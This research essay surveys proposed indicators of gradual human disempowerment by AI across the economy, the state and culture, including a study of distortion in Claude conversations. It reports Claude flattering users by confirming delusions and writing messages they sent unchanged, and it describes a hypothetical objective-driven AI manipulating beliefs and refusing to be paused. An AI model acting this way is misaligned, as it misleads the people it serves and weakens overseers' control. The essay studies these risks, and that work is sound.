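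One commenter on the post liked the idea but said it misses much of what goes wrong. Testers will mostly plant errors they expect and can easily construct. More importantly, an institution's incentives can make oversight fail even when the reviewer does everything right. An organization may ignore a warning because acting on it would create legal liability, or respond too slowly to a correctly identified problem. To detect this, a tester would have to follow the warning after the reviewer raises it and record whether anyone stopped the decision, how long that took and what happened to the reviewer.

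Even this longer test would miss the 2025 paper's example of a board that cannot overrule its AI without hurting the company, because the AI has made no error to catch. To cover that example, a researcher would need cases where the AI's recommendation is good by the institution's own standard but the people it affects want something else, and would record how often those people get their way. Such cases are hard to plant in a test, but they occur naturally in layoffs and branch closures.

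### POWER and the unlabeled remote control

The post also points to POWER, a general mathematical measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power over their surroundings. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The definition doesn't require the agent to be an AI, so researchers could apply it to people.

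The definition uses a simplified world made of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and actions that move the agent between them. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. For an agent in state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the agent would collect, starting from s, if it pursued R as well as possible. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it did not choose. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E averages over goals drawn from a distribution the researcher picks. POWER is therefore how well an agent would do on average if someone gave it a random goal and it pursued that goal perfectly.

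In a small example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent outcomes takes the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. With n outcomes, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

The post's counterexample is an AI that gives you a remote control to the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. Suppose the remote has 99 buttons, each of which leads to a different permanent outcome. Your POWER is 0.99, almost the maximum, because the formula assumes you press the best button for whatever goal you have. But you can only press one at random, which earns 1/2 on average, the same as the dead end.

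An older measure called empowerment has the same weakness. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach within a set number of steps, and a person with the unlabeled remote can reach many states.

Turner and colleagues anticipated the problem. They note in an appendix that a reader could choose a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces perfect play with the best plan the agent knows for each goal.

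The example has five final outcomes, two of which can be reached only through a pair of actions among an astronomically large number. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes and 5/6 once it can reach all five. Only the agent's knowledge differs between these cases. By this version, labeling the buttons on the remote would raise your score from 0.5 to 0.99.

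The second version is much more useful for studying people because it suggests an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people goals, let them pursue those goals with and without an AI system, and record how far they get. The programmer would do well on this test if she could get the AI to build whatever the researchers assigned. But the result would hold only while the AI cooperated, so researchers would also want to repeat the test after removing the AI or changing its instructions.

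Researchers would still have to choose the goals, so the problem of the missing reference point remains. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and that some distributions give even a dead end the highest possible score, since an agent whose only goal is to be there has all it wants. An average over every possible goal would consist mostly of goals that no person has. If researchers averaged over people's present goals instead, the score would rise when a media company taught its audience to want what they were going to get anyway. Researchers could hold the goals fixed at some earlier date, but then every sincere change of mind would look like a loss.

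POWER also scores one agent at a time. Another commenter on the post asked whether the people in Iain Banks's Culture novels are empowered or pets. They can do almost anything they like with their own lives, so they would score very high on personal goals. But they have no power over the Minds, the superintelligent machines that run their civilization. A measure of personal options would not detect this pleasant form of relative disempowerment.

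*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes metrics of human power that an AI system could try to increase and distribute fairly. The post warns that a measure of empowerment is not necessarily a good target for an AI, and the possible side effects listed in the paper support this warning. An AI with this objective might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it, or widen the gap in power between itself and individual people. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect what others can achieve, which makes up most of their influence over a state or an economy.

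### Counting decisive coalitions

People exercise much of their influence in groups, by voting, sitting on boards or negotiating. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which RAND published in April, models such groups using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers that can settle an outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that ability without any one of its members.

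Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three ways AI can erode people's ability to decide things together. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI systems have no vote but shape which options people see.

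A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the count, though the example does not come from RAND. Any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
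|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold a majority, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human, so the three people must be unanimous to get their way without any AI's agreement. After a third replacement, the remaining people always need an AI's agreement, and the three AI members can settle any question among themselves.

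An adoption figure for this committee would rise by 20 percentage points at a time, and so would the AI members' share of voting power on a standard index such as Shapley and Shubik's, which gives every member an equal share. The coalition count drops fastest at the beginning, from ten to four to one, because it measures whether people can act without the AI members. Four people who agree can always outvote one AI member, so the count arguably exaggerates the first step. But people on committees often disagree, and the AI member decides whenever the four split evenly.

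The example also shows why one metric is not enough. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so its size does not reveal the change. Suppose instead that AI replaces nobody, but two people lose their seats. The remaining three people can form three minimal coalitions of two members each. These coalitions are all human, so only their smaller number and size show that fewer people are deciding.

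Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They offer it as the point of irreversibility, so that an organization can monitor how close it is to that point. This condition alone describes how concentrated power is, not who holds it. A human dictator meets it, and so does a jury that must be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. The committee of five AI systems does not meet it, since any three of them can settle a vote.

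Researchers would have to combine the terminal state with the composition of the coalition to recognize the outcome that worries them. Boudreaux's argument that people could not recover also depends on facts outside the count: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly.

Counting members misses agenda control almost by definition. Suppose the all-human committee is choosing a contractor, and an AI system has cut forty bids to three before the meeting. All ten coalitions are human, but the AI has already excluded 37 of the bids. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest pathway, because people would not know about the options they never saw. An auditor could put a few excluded bids back in at random and see how often the committee picks one of them. If it often does, the AI's shortlist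 is determining choices that the committee believes it makes itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a related problem for one person who takes advice from an AI.

Counting members as human or AI also does not show whose wishes they follow. An AI representative that votes as an absent person would have voted may preserve that person's influence, whereas one that follows its manufacturer's wishes does not. Five copies of the same model may vote alike on everything, which would make them closer to one member than to five. And a human member who simply repeats what a chatbot recommends would still count as human. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, expects politicians to gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT.

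Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. This is easiest to accept for courts, boards and legislatures, where rules specify who decides. No such rules determine which songs become popular or which skills employers stop paying for, so researchers would have to decide who the members of a culture or a labor market are before they could count coalitions in it. Two teams could reasonably disagree about who belongs.

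RAND is now turning the model into what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Besides override rates, he suggests tracking how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of task an AI handles. Organizations could start recording all of these now. The auditors will have to examine workplaces as well as AI models, because the same AI model can advise the judge in one court and in effect replace the judge in another.

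Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, and want policymakers to consider minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions.

### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

The most ambitious plan for measurement is the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which is meant to track how much agency people are losing. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, and others were "trying to make" it. No data from the index appear to have been published by December 2026. When Moon and Boudreaux published their model eight months after the interview, they wrote that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

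Duvenaud explained that the work is slow because putting a number on a claim such as "people can no longer advocate for their own interests" requires researchers to define what it means for a group to want something and to say what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. If a government cuts fuel taxes when both most voters and oil companies want the cut, the match between opinion and policy is weak evidence that voters had any influence. The informative cases are those where voters and powerful organizations want different things.

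He also doubts that familiar statistics, such as the share of people in work, measure the right thing. In a separate project, he and several others, including Alec Radford, who helped create the GPT models, are training language models only on text from before a date such as 1930. They plan to test how well such a model predicts later material, such as headlines from 1940, and to improve their method until it works on the past. They could then apply the method to a current model and ask about 2035. This would let researchers forecast things that are hard to reduce to a number. But predicted headlines would not measure human influence, so someone would still have to judge whether the people in the stories were in charge of anything.

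*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a different kind of compound measure, intended to compare how much power various groups have to shape the development and use of AI. Such an index might show power moving from the public to AI developers, but because developers are also people, it would not show whether humanity as a whole was losing influence. It would help show how influence is distributed among people, which a single score for humanity does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges this limit in its own 0-to-1 rating of human agency. A society in which a thousand executives kept full control and everyone else lost it could get the same rating as one in which everybody lost a little.

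To test whether changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, researchers have to see which system changed first. An index that averaged the three would also hide that order, and a gain in one could cancel out a loss in another. Index builders would do better to publish a separate series for each system, even if they also publish a total.

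## Indicators for the economy and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose four main economic measures: labor's share of income, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Only the first has a long official record. In the United States, it fell to its lowest recorded level in 2026, but that doesn't by itself confirm gradual disempowerment.

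### Labor's share of income

American workers received 52.8 percent of the value that businesses outside farming produced in the second quarter of 2026. That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau counts wages, benefits and employers' contributions, and estimates the labor income of the self-employed by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees. The figure excludes government, nonprofits and households, so it covers about three quarters of the economy.

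The Commerce Department publishes a different measure, which covers the whole economy but leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. By this measure, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. The 60 percent in the 2025 paper comes from another dataset, so part of the difference between the two figures is due to the change of definition.

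In the bureau's own series, labor's share fell from 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. On this measure, the paper's claim that labor's share has been remarkably stable for over a century was already out of date for the United States when the paper appeared.

AI cannot explain most of the fall in labor's share of income. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dates its start to 2001, more than twenty years before ChatGPT. In a November 2026 speech summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and became particularly steep in the past year. Part of the decline reflects changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital. For the rest, Barr listed three explanations from the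 research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI.

The record low also has a more ordinary immediate cause. Labor's share equals the cost of labor in each unit of output divided by the price of that unit:

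labor share = unit labor cost / price of output

In the second quarter, the business sector's unit labor cost rose at an annual rate of 1.2 percent, while its output prices rose at a rate of 7.4 percent. Hours worked rose slightly, and productivity grew at a modest 1.2 percent. Prices rose much faster than pay. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect hours to fall and productivity to jump.

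The third quarter fits that description a little better. Outside farming, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and unit labor cost fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). By the formula above, labor's share must have dropped again unless prices fell at least as fast. But productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so this figure doesn't mean much without several more like it.

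Workers lost much of their share of income during the long decline before 2022, so researchers can test this indicator without waiting for AI's effects. They could check whether governments and employers became less responsive to workers over those years, and whether responsiveness fell most where labor's share fell most. If not, labor's share would be a poor warning sign of political disempowerment.

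A companion measure is household consumption as a share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 70 percent in the US and use it to show that the economy still produces mostly for people. If computing infrastructure took up a growing share of output, consumption's share would fall even if living standards kept rising, so it could reveal relative disempowerment that income figures miss. However, a temporary boom in construction or other investment would also lower it.

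People who earn less from work could in principle keep their economic influence by owning assets. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, the richest tenth of households held nearly three quarters of US wealth and the bottom half held about 2 percent. Households between the middle and the top tenth owned only 17 percent of publicly traded stocks. A shift from wages to profits therefore moves economic influence from most people to a few, even if no AI controls anything.

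### AI's share of GDP

National accounts traditionally divide income between labor and capital, and AI's earnings count as capital income because somebody owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues want a separate category for these earnings. The international standard for national accounts, which the United Nations revised in 2025, treats AI as a kind of software and encourages countries to show it separately, but most countries will take years to adopt the revision. Figures on spending for chips and data centers are easier to find, but they record the cost of building AI and give little indication of how much of the economy's work it does.

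The harder problem is that GDP counts AI services at their price, however much human work they replace. Suppose a law firm pays paralegals $1 million a year to review documents, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $50,000. The AI now does all of the review, but its sales come to only $50,000. The other $950,000 becomes profit for the firm or savings for its clients. As AI gets cheaper, its measured share of GDP could shrink even as people do less of the work.

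A statistician could instead value the AI's work at what people would have charged for it, which gives $1 million. But this would vastly overstate the value of work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as summarizing every email in an office. In the law firm the two methods differ by a factor of 20, and across an economy the gap could be much wider.

### Corporate decisions and unsupervised spending

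One proposed measure is the fraction of major decisions that AI mostly makes, but the result depends on how researchers define making a decision. Suppose an AI system screens 500 possible acquisitions and recommends one, analysts check the figures with a second AI system, and the board approves the purchase after twenty minutes. People made the whole decision if the definition is based on formal authority, but almost none of it if the definition is based on who originated the idea. If all major decisions were made this way, the measure would be near 0 percent under the first definition and near 100 percent under the second. The second is also hard to apply, because a company's accounts record that it bought a rival or closed a factory but seldom record who had the idea.

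A survey could measure AI's role in a firm's large decisions by taking every decision above a fixed sum, say 1 percent of yearly revenue, and recording who drew up the options, who recommended one and what the board changed. Firms might exaggerate AI's role to investors and play it down to regulators, so someone outside the firm would need to see the board papers.

Spending is easier to measure because every payment leaves a record. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard introduced services that let AI agents pay for things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, distinguishes purchases that the buyer approves on the spot from those that an agent makes later under earlier instructions. If payment companies published separate totals for the two kinds, researchers could track unsupervised AI spending month by month. They would have to compare it with spending through trading algorithms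 and automated advertising auctions, which have operated without case-by-case approval for years.

The total would also count every dollar equally. An agent that reorders $1 million of printer paper under a fixed contract has less influence than one that spends $20,000 on a school's history curriculum.

### Losing a job and losing influence

Employment is an imperfect indicator of people's influence. A claims handler who approves whatever the software recommends still has a job but has lost influence over the decisions. A laid-off engineer with savings and a union of former colleagues may still be able to put pressure on her old employer.

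Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers blame on AI. The count depends on what employers choose to announce. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, and a company that fears bad publicity can leave AI out.

Companies can also cut back by hiring fewer people, which weakens workers' bargaining power less visibly than layoffs do. People a company never hired cannot strike against it, and layoff counts do not include them. They also miss the years of practice that would let them judge an AI's work later.

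Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use AI, which seems closer to influence. Software sorts samples of conversations with the company's Claude models into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, automation accounted for 49 percent of use in Claude's consumer app and augmentation for 47 percent. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, automation accounted for 77 percent. In the January 2026 edition, augmentation led again in the app, 52 percent to 45.

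These categories do not correspond to gaining and losing influence. A manager who tells Claude to format a report has automated a task but given up nothing she cares about. If she instead spends an hour discussing with Claude which of two people to fire, and then does what it suggests, the conversation counts as augmentation. The index is useful for finding where people hand over whole tasks, but a researcher would still have to find out who made the decisions around those tasks.

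### When workers become supervisors

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers the early use of generative AI at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. The team reported that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, stopped talking to customers and began to oversee customers' conversations with a bot.

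A supervisor can have a great deal of influence or very little. Nuclear plant operators supervise automated equipment and have interesting, well-paid jobs. Many factory machine operators do the same in principle, but they earn less, and employers struggle to fill the posts. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging with AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting. They found no consistent evidence on whether AI raises or lowers the skill a job requires.

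They did find that companies used AI in quite different ways and that employees had a lot of say in how they used it. This counts somewhat against the claim that competition leaves firms no choice. But firms have the most freedom in an early experiment, before a rival has shown that one way is cheaper. Studying the same companies again in five years would be a better test.

Some projects require a worker to consult experts from several fields and combine their advice, which Armstrong and Shah call the cafeteria problem. Companies in the study have tried using AI to predict what those experts would say, based on their past work. If colleagues consult the prediction instead of the expert, she loses influence but keeps her job, title and salary, so employment statistics would not register the change.

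We can't tell from the study how common any of this is, because the companies were large and willing to take part and the evidence is mostly interviews. Grants from Google and the Siegel Family Endowment funded the work. AI agents have also improved a great deal since the interviews ended. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August 2026 position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi worry that people supervising agents may stop paying attention if they get constant requests for approval, and that long automation may erode the skills they need to supervise.

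A follow-up could ask the same workers each year whether they can change the instructions of the AI they oversee, whether they can stop it, and whether the people they refer cases to have more authority than they do. Unlike a count of supervisory jobs, the answers would distinguish workers who can control the system, like nuclear operators, from those who only tend it, like machine minders.

### Making and applying the law

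For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Legal scholars already do this. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found that federal statutes in the United States and Germany grew substantially from 1994 to 2018, both in length and in the number of links between them. This growth came before AI could draft usable text, so further growth would not be evidence that AI was responsible.

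Legal complexity could also rise while people understood more, because a tenant with a good chatbot may be able to follow a housing law that she couldn't understand before. She would then depend on the chatbot to know her own rights. A comprehension test could separate these effects by asking people what a law requires of them, first unaided and then with an AI. If the unaided scores fell year after year while the aided scores held steady, people would be losing the ability to deal with the law on their own, which is what the 2025 paper warns about.

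Governments have begun to use AI to help write laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft and review legislation, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Neither case shows how much human judgment the AI replaces. Legislators have long introduced bills that somebody else wrote. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found about 10,000 bills in US states that were copied almost entirely from texts by lobbyists and advocacy groups. The public may lose influence if AI replaces a legislator's own staff, but might gain some if it replaces an industry lobbyist. Records of AI drafting should therefore include who used to do the work.

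Some of the best evidence of AI use in courts has come from mistakes. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing error-ridden orders, which the judges had issued and later withdrew. Officially, a human judge made each decision. The public found out because the mistakes were crude enough for lawyers to notice. Better AI will make fewer such mistakes, so they will reveal less about AI use even if judges rely on it more. To track that reliance, courts would have to log when they use AI.

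AI can have more influence over benefits decisions than the formal rules suggest. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. A human clinician must make any final refusal, so officially AI refuses no one. But the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save. Better indicators of AI's influence would be how long clinicians spend on each case, how often they disagree with the software, and how many refusals patients overturn on appeal. Because the trial covers only some states, researchers can compare refusals and delays there with those elsewhere.

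Official registers of government AI systems are a starting point. The US federal inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses of AI. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools that matter most to the public, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records as of January 2025. A rise in the British total next year could mean that departments are using more AI or only that more of them are publishing the required records. Registers also count systems without weighting them by importance, so a chatbot that gives park opening hours adds as much to the total as a tool that helps assess asylum claims.

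### Soldiers, taxes and votes

The American inventory leaves out most of what the military does, although the 2025 argument depends partly on soldiers' ability to refuse an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes defense contractors' software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and attack targets. It also describes the US military's plan to connect its forces through a shared command system, in which AI would analyze incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in this system and measure progress toward its goals.

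That framework would measure how well the system works. A researcher studying disempowerment would want to know how many people could stop an operation by refusing to take part, and whether that number is falling. For a drone strike, one might count the people between the order and the launch who could halt it. Troop numbers are a poor substitute, because an army of constant size could have far fewer such people than it did ten years ago. Governments are unlikely to publish these figures, though parliamentary committees with security clearance could collect them.

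Tax data, by contrast, are public and go back decades. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and corporate income taxes about a tenth, so the government still depends heavily on people who work. If that changed, the reasoning behind the studies of oil states would begin to apply, though there are many doubts about those studies.

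The series needs some adjusting first. Individual income taxes also fall on dividends and capital gains, so a stock market boom driven by AI would push up the "individual" share even though the money came from AI profits. Tariff revenue more than doubled in the 2025 fiscal year, which, for reasons unrelated to AI, lowered the share that comes from taxing work. A useful indicator would separate tax on wages from tax on everything else and follow each as a share of total revenue. It would show whether the state's dependence on workers was declining, years before anyone could tell whether the state had stopped responding to their interests.

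Researchers can build on existing work on public opinion and policy to find out whether the state has stopped responding to its citizens. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey results with whether 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 were adopted. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of affluent people and organized interest groups. Critics pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most issues, which leaves relatively few cases that show whose preferences prevailed.

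Repeating the same method every few years could provide an indicator of how well democratic mechanisms work. The results could also challenge the theory. If average citizens had little influence before AI, they have less to lose, and Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain why institutions still served them. They would presumably answer that governments still needed people's work and taxes.

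### Following money from AI into politics

To see whether a loss of influence in the economy spreads to the state, Kulveit and colleagues ask for early warning signs and studies of AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. AI companies' political spending looks like the obvious place to start, because it leaves records and the companies have a clear interest in the outcome.

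In August 2025, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by more than $100 million, to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. A single total for the industry's election spending would add these sums together, even though the two sides are working against each other.

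Lobbying reports also have gaps. Companies in the United States must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which issues they raise, but not which side they took. Amazon and Microsoft lobby on many issues besides AI, including taxes and defense contracts, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of their total spending went to AI. Some political nonprofits can also keep their donors secret.

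Even with perfect records, researchers could not infer influence from the amounts spent, because companies spend most when they expect a close fight or fear that they are losing. California and New York both enacted safety laws for advanced AI in the months after Leading the Future appeared, but New York's governor obtained changes that brought the final law closer to California's lighter version. A count of bills passed and defeated would miss those changes and could suggest that the money had failed. Comparing successive drafts with companies' written requests would reveal more about who got their way.

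To establish mutual reinforcement, a researcher would have to show that AI profits increase political spending, that the spending changes a law, that the law leads to more automation, and that the automation raises profits again. Records exist for the first step and partly for the second. The third is difficult to show because companies might have automated just as fast under the old law.

Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Historians know a great deal about how it did so, largely because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Most became public in the 1990s, about forty years after the campaign began. If research on AI has to wait for the same kind of evidence, the findings will come too late for anyone to use them.

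For now the money also represents the influence of people, such as Brockman and the investors. It would become evidence of a shift of influence from people to AI only if AI systems began choosing the candidates, writing the arguments and setting the budgets. A researcher could ask political committees to disclose whether AI systems do any of this now, while there is probably little to report.

### Sorting the measures

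The table ranks the measures by how soon researchers could use them. Those in the first group already have published figures, but several need work before researchers can learn much about AI from them.

| Measure | Status | What researchers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Measured now | A way to separate AI's effect from prices, market power and weak bargaining |
| Household consumption's share of GDP | Measured now | A way to tell a building boom from a lasting change |
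| Layoffs that companies blame on AI | Measured now | An independent check on the companies' reasons |
| Revenue from taxing work | Measured now | Separate figures for tax on wages and tax on investment income |
| Length and cross-references of laws | Measured now | Tests of whether people understand the laws that affect them |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Measurable with new data | Totals from payment companies, split by type of approval |
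| Workers' authority over the AI they supervise | Measurable with new data | Yearly surveys of the same workers |
| AI in courts and benefits decisions | Measurable with new data | Case records that include time spent, disagreements and appeals |
| People able to stop a military operation | Measurable with new data | Access for legislators or inspectors with security clearance |
| Citizens' effect on policy | Measurable with new data | A current version of Gilens and Page's dataset |
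| AI's share of GDP | Not yet defined well enough | Agreement on how to value work that AI has made cheap |
| Major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Not yet defined well enough | A rule for dividing credit between whoever proposes and whoever approves |
| Spread of lost influence from the economy to the state | Not yet defined well enough | A way to tell what political spending changed |

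## Indicators for culture and individual judgment

A person can keep her job, her vote and her savings and still lose influence if the beliefs and wishes behind her choices increasingly come from an AI system. Wages and tax records would not show this. The first large study of this was *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published in January 2026. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, whose Claude chatbot the team studied. Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

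### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The study is about situational disempowerment, which occurs to the extent that people's beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she does not believe that. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and get one that does not reflect her view.

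Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see clearly or act on their values, so someone with GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Having few options doesn't count, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered in this sense. The 2025 paper is mainly about people's options shrinking, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the process it describes could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

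Transcripts rarely reveal a person's deeper values. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated each conversation's potential to distort the person's judgment, and looked separately for signs that it had done so. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could mislead her patients whether or not she ever does.

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses AI models to label conversations and shows researchers only totals and summaries of similar cases. The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's published summary.

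| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI on right and wrong |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

Distortion of actions is the most common kind of distortion in moderate cases and the least common in severe ones. An indicator based only on severe cases would therefore rank the dangers differently from one that also included moderate cases.

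The rates of severe cases are also the most vulnerable to labeling errors. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but that margin allows Opus to rate a conversation "severe" when a person would rate it "moderate." The sample contained roughly 1,100 severe cases of belief distortion. If Opus had wrongly rated just one in every 3,000 conversations as severe, more than 40 percent of those cases would be errors. The rates could also be too low, because the first screening lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

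The rates also don't measure how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year. If severe belief distortion occurred at random across conversations, about 14 percent of users would experience it at least once that year. If it occurred only among people who experience it in every conversation, fewer than one in a thousand would. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which is closer to the truth because they analyzed each conversation separately.

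Analyzing each exchange separately also hides habits that form slowly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the person cannot reconstruct the route alone, though no single exchange would have looked alarming.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors," conditions they expected to make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily life in 1 in 2,500, and submission to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. The potential for distortion mostly rose with the severity of each factor. But the same model rated both the distortion potential and the factors from the same transcript, so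 a conversation that seemed troubling on one scale may have received higher ratings on the others.

Users generally asked for the responses they got, and few pushed back. Some believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and Claude told them they were right. Others asked Claude to judge a partner, and Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic. In the action cases, Claude often wrote complete messages to romantic interests, which users appeared to send unchanged.

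The study found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The evidence was usually a remark later in the same conversation, such as regret about a message Claude had drafted. The study would miss someone who regretted the message a week later and never told Claude, so the true rates could be higher. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

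### What users liked, and what rose

Sharma and colleagues applied the same labels to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgments that were not their own. It stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed. Ratings are therefore a poor warning sign for the most common kind of severe distortion.

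Companies use human ratings to train their models, which could make the problem worse. To check, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which is trained to score responses roughly as people would. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the rest, so on these prompts the preference model neither worsened the problem nor corrected it.

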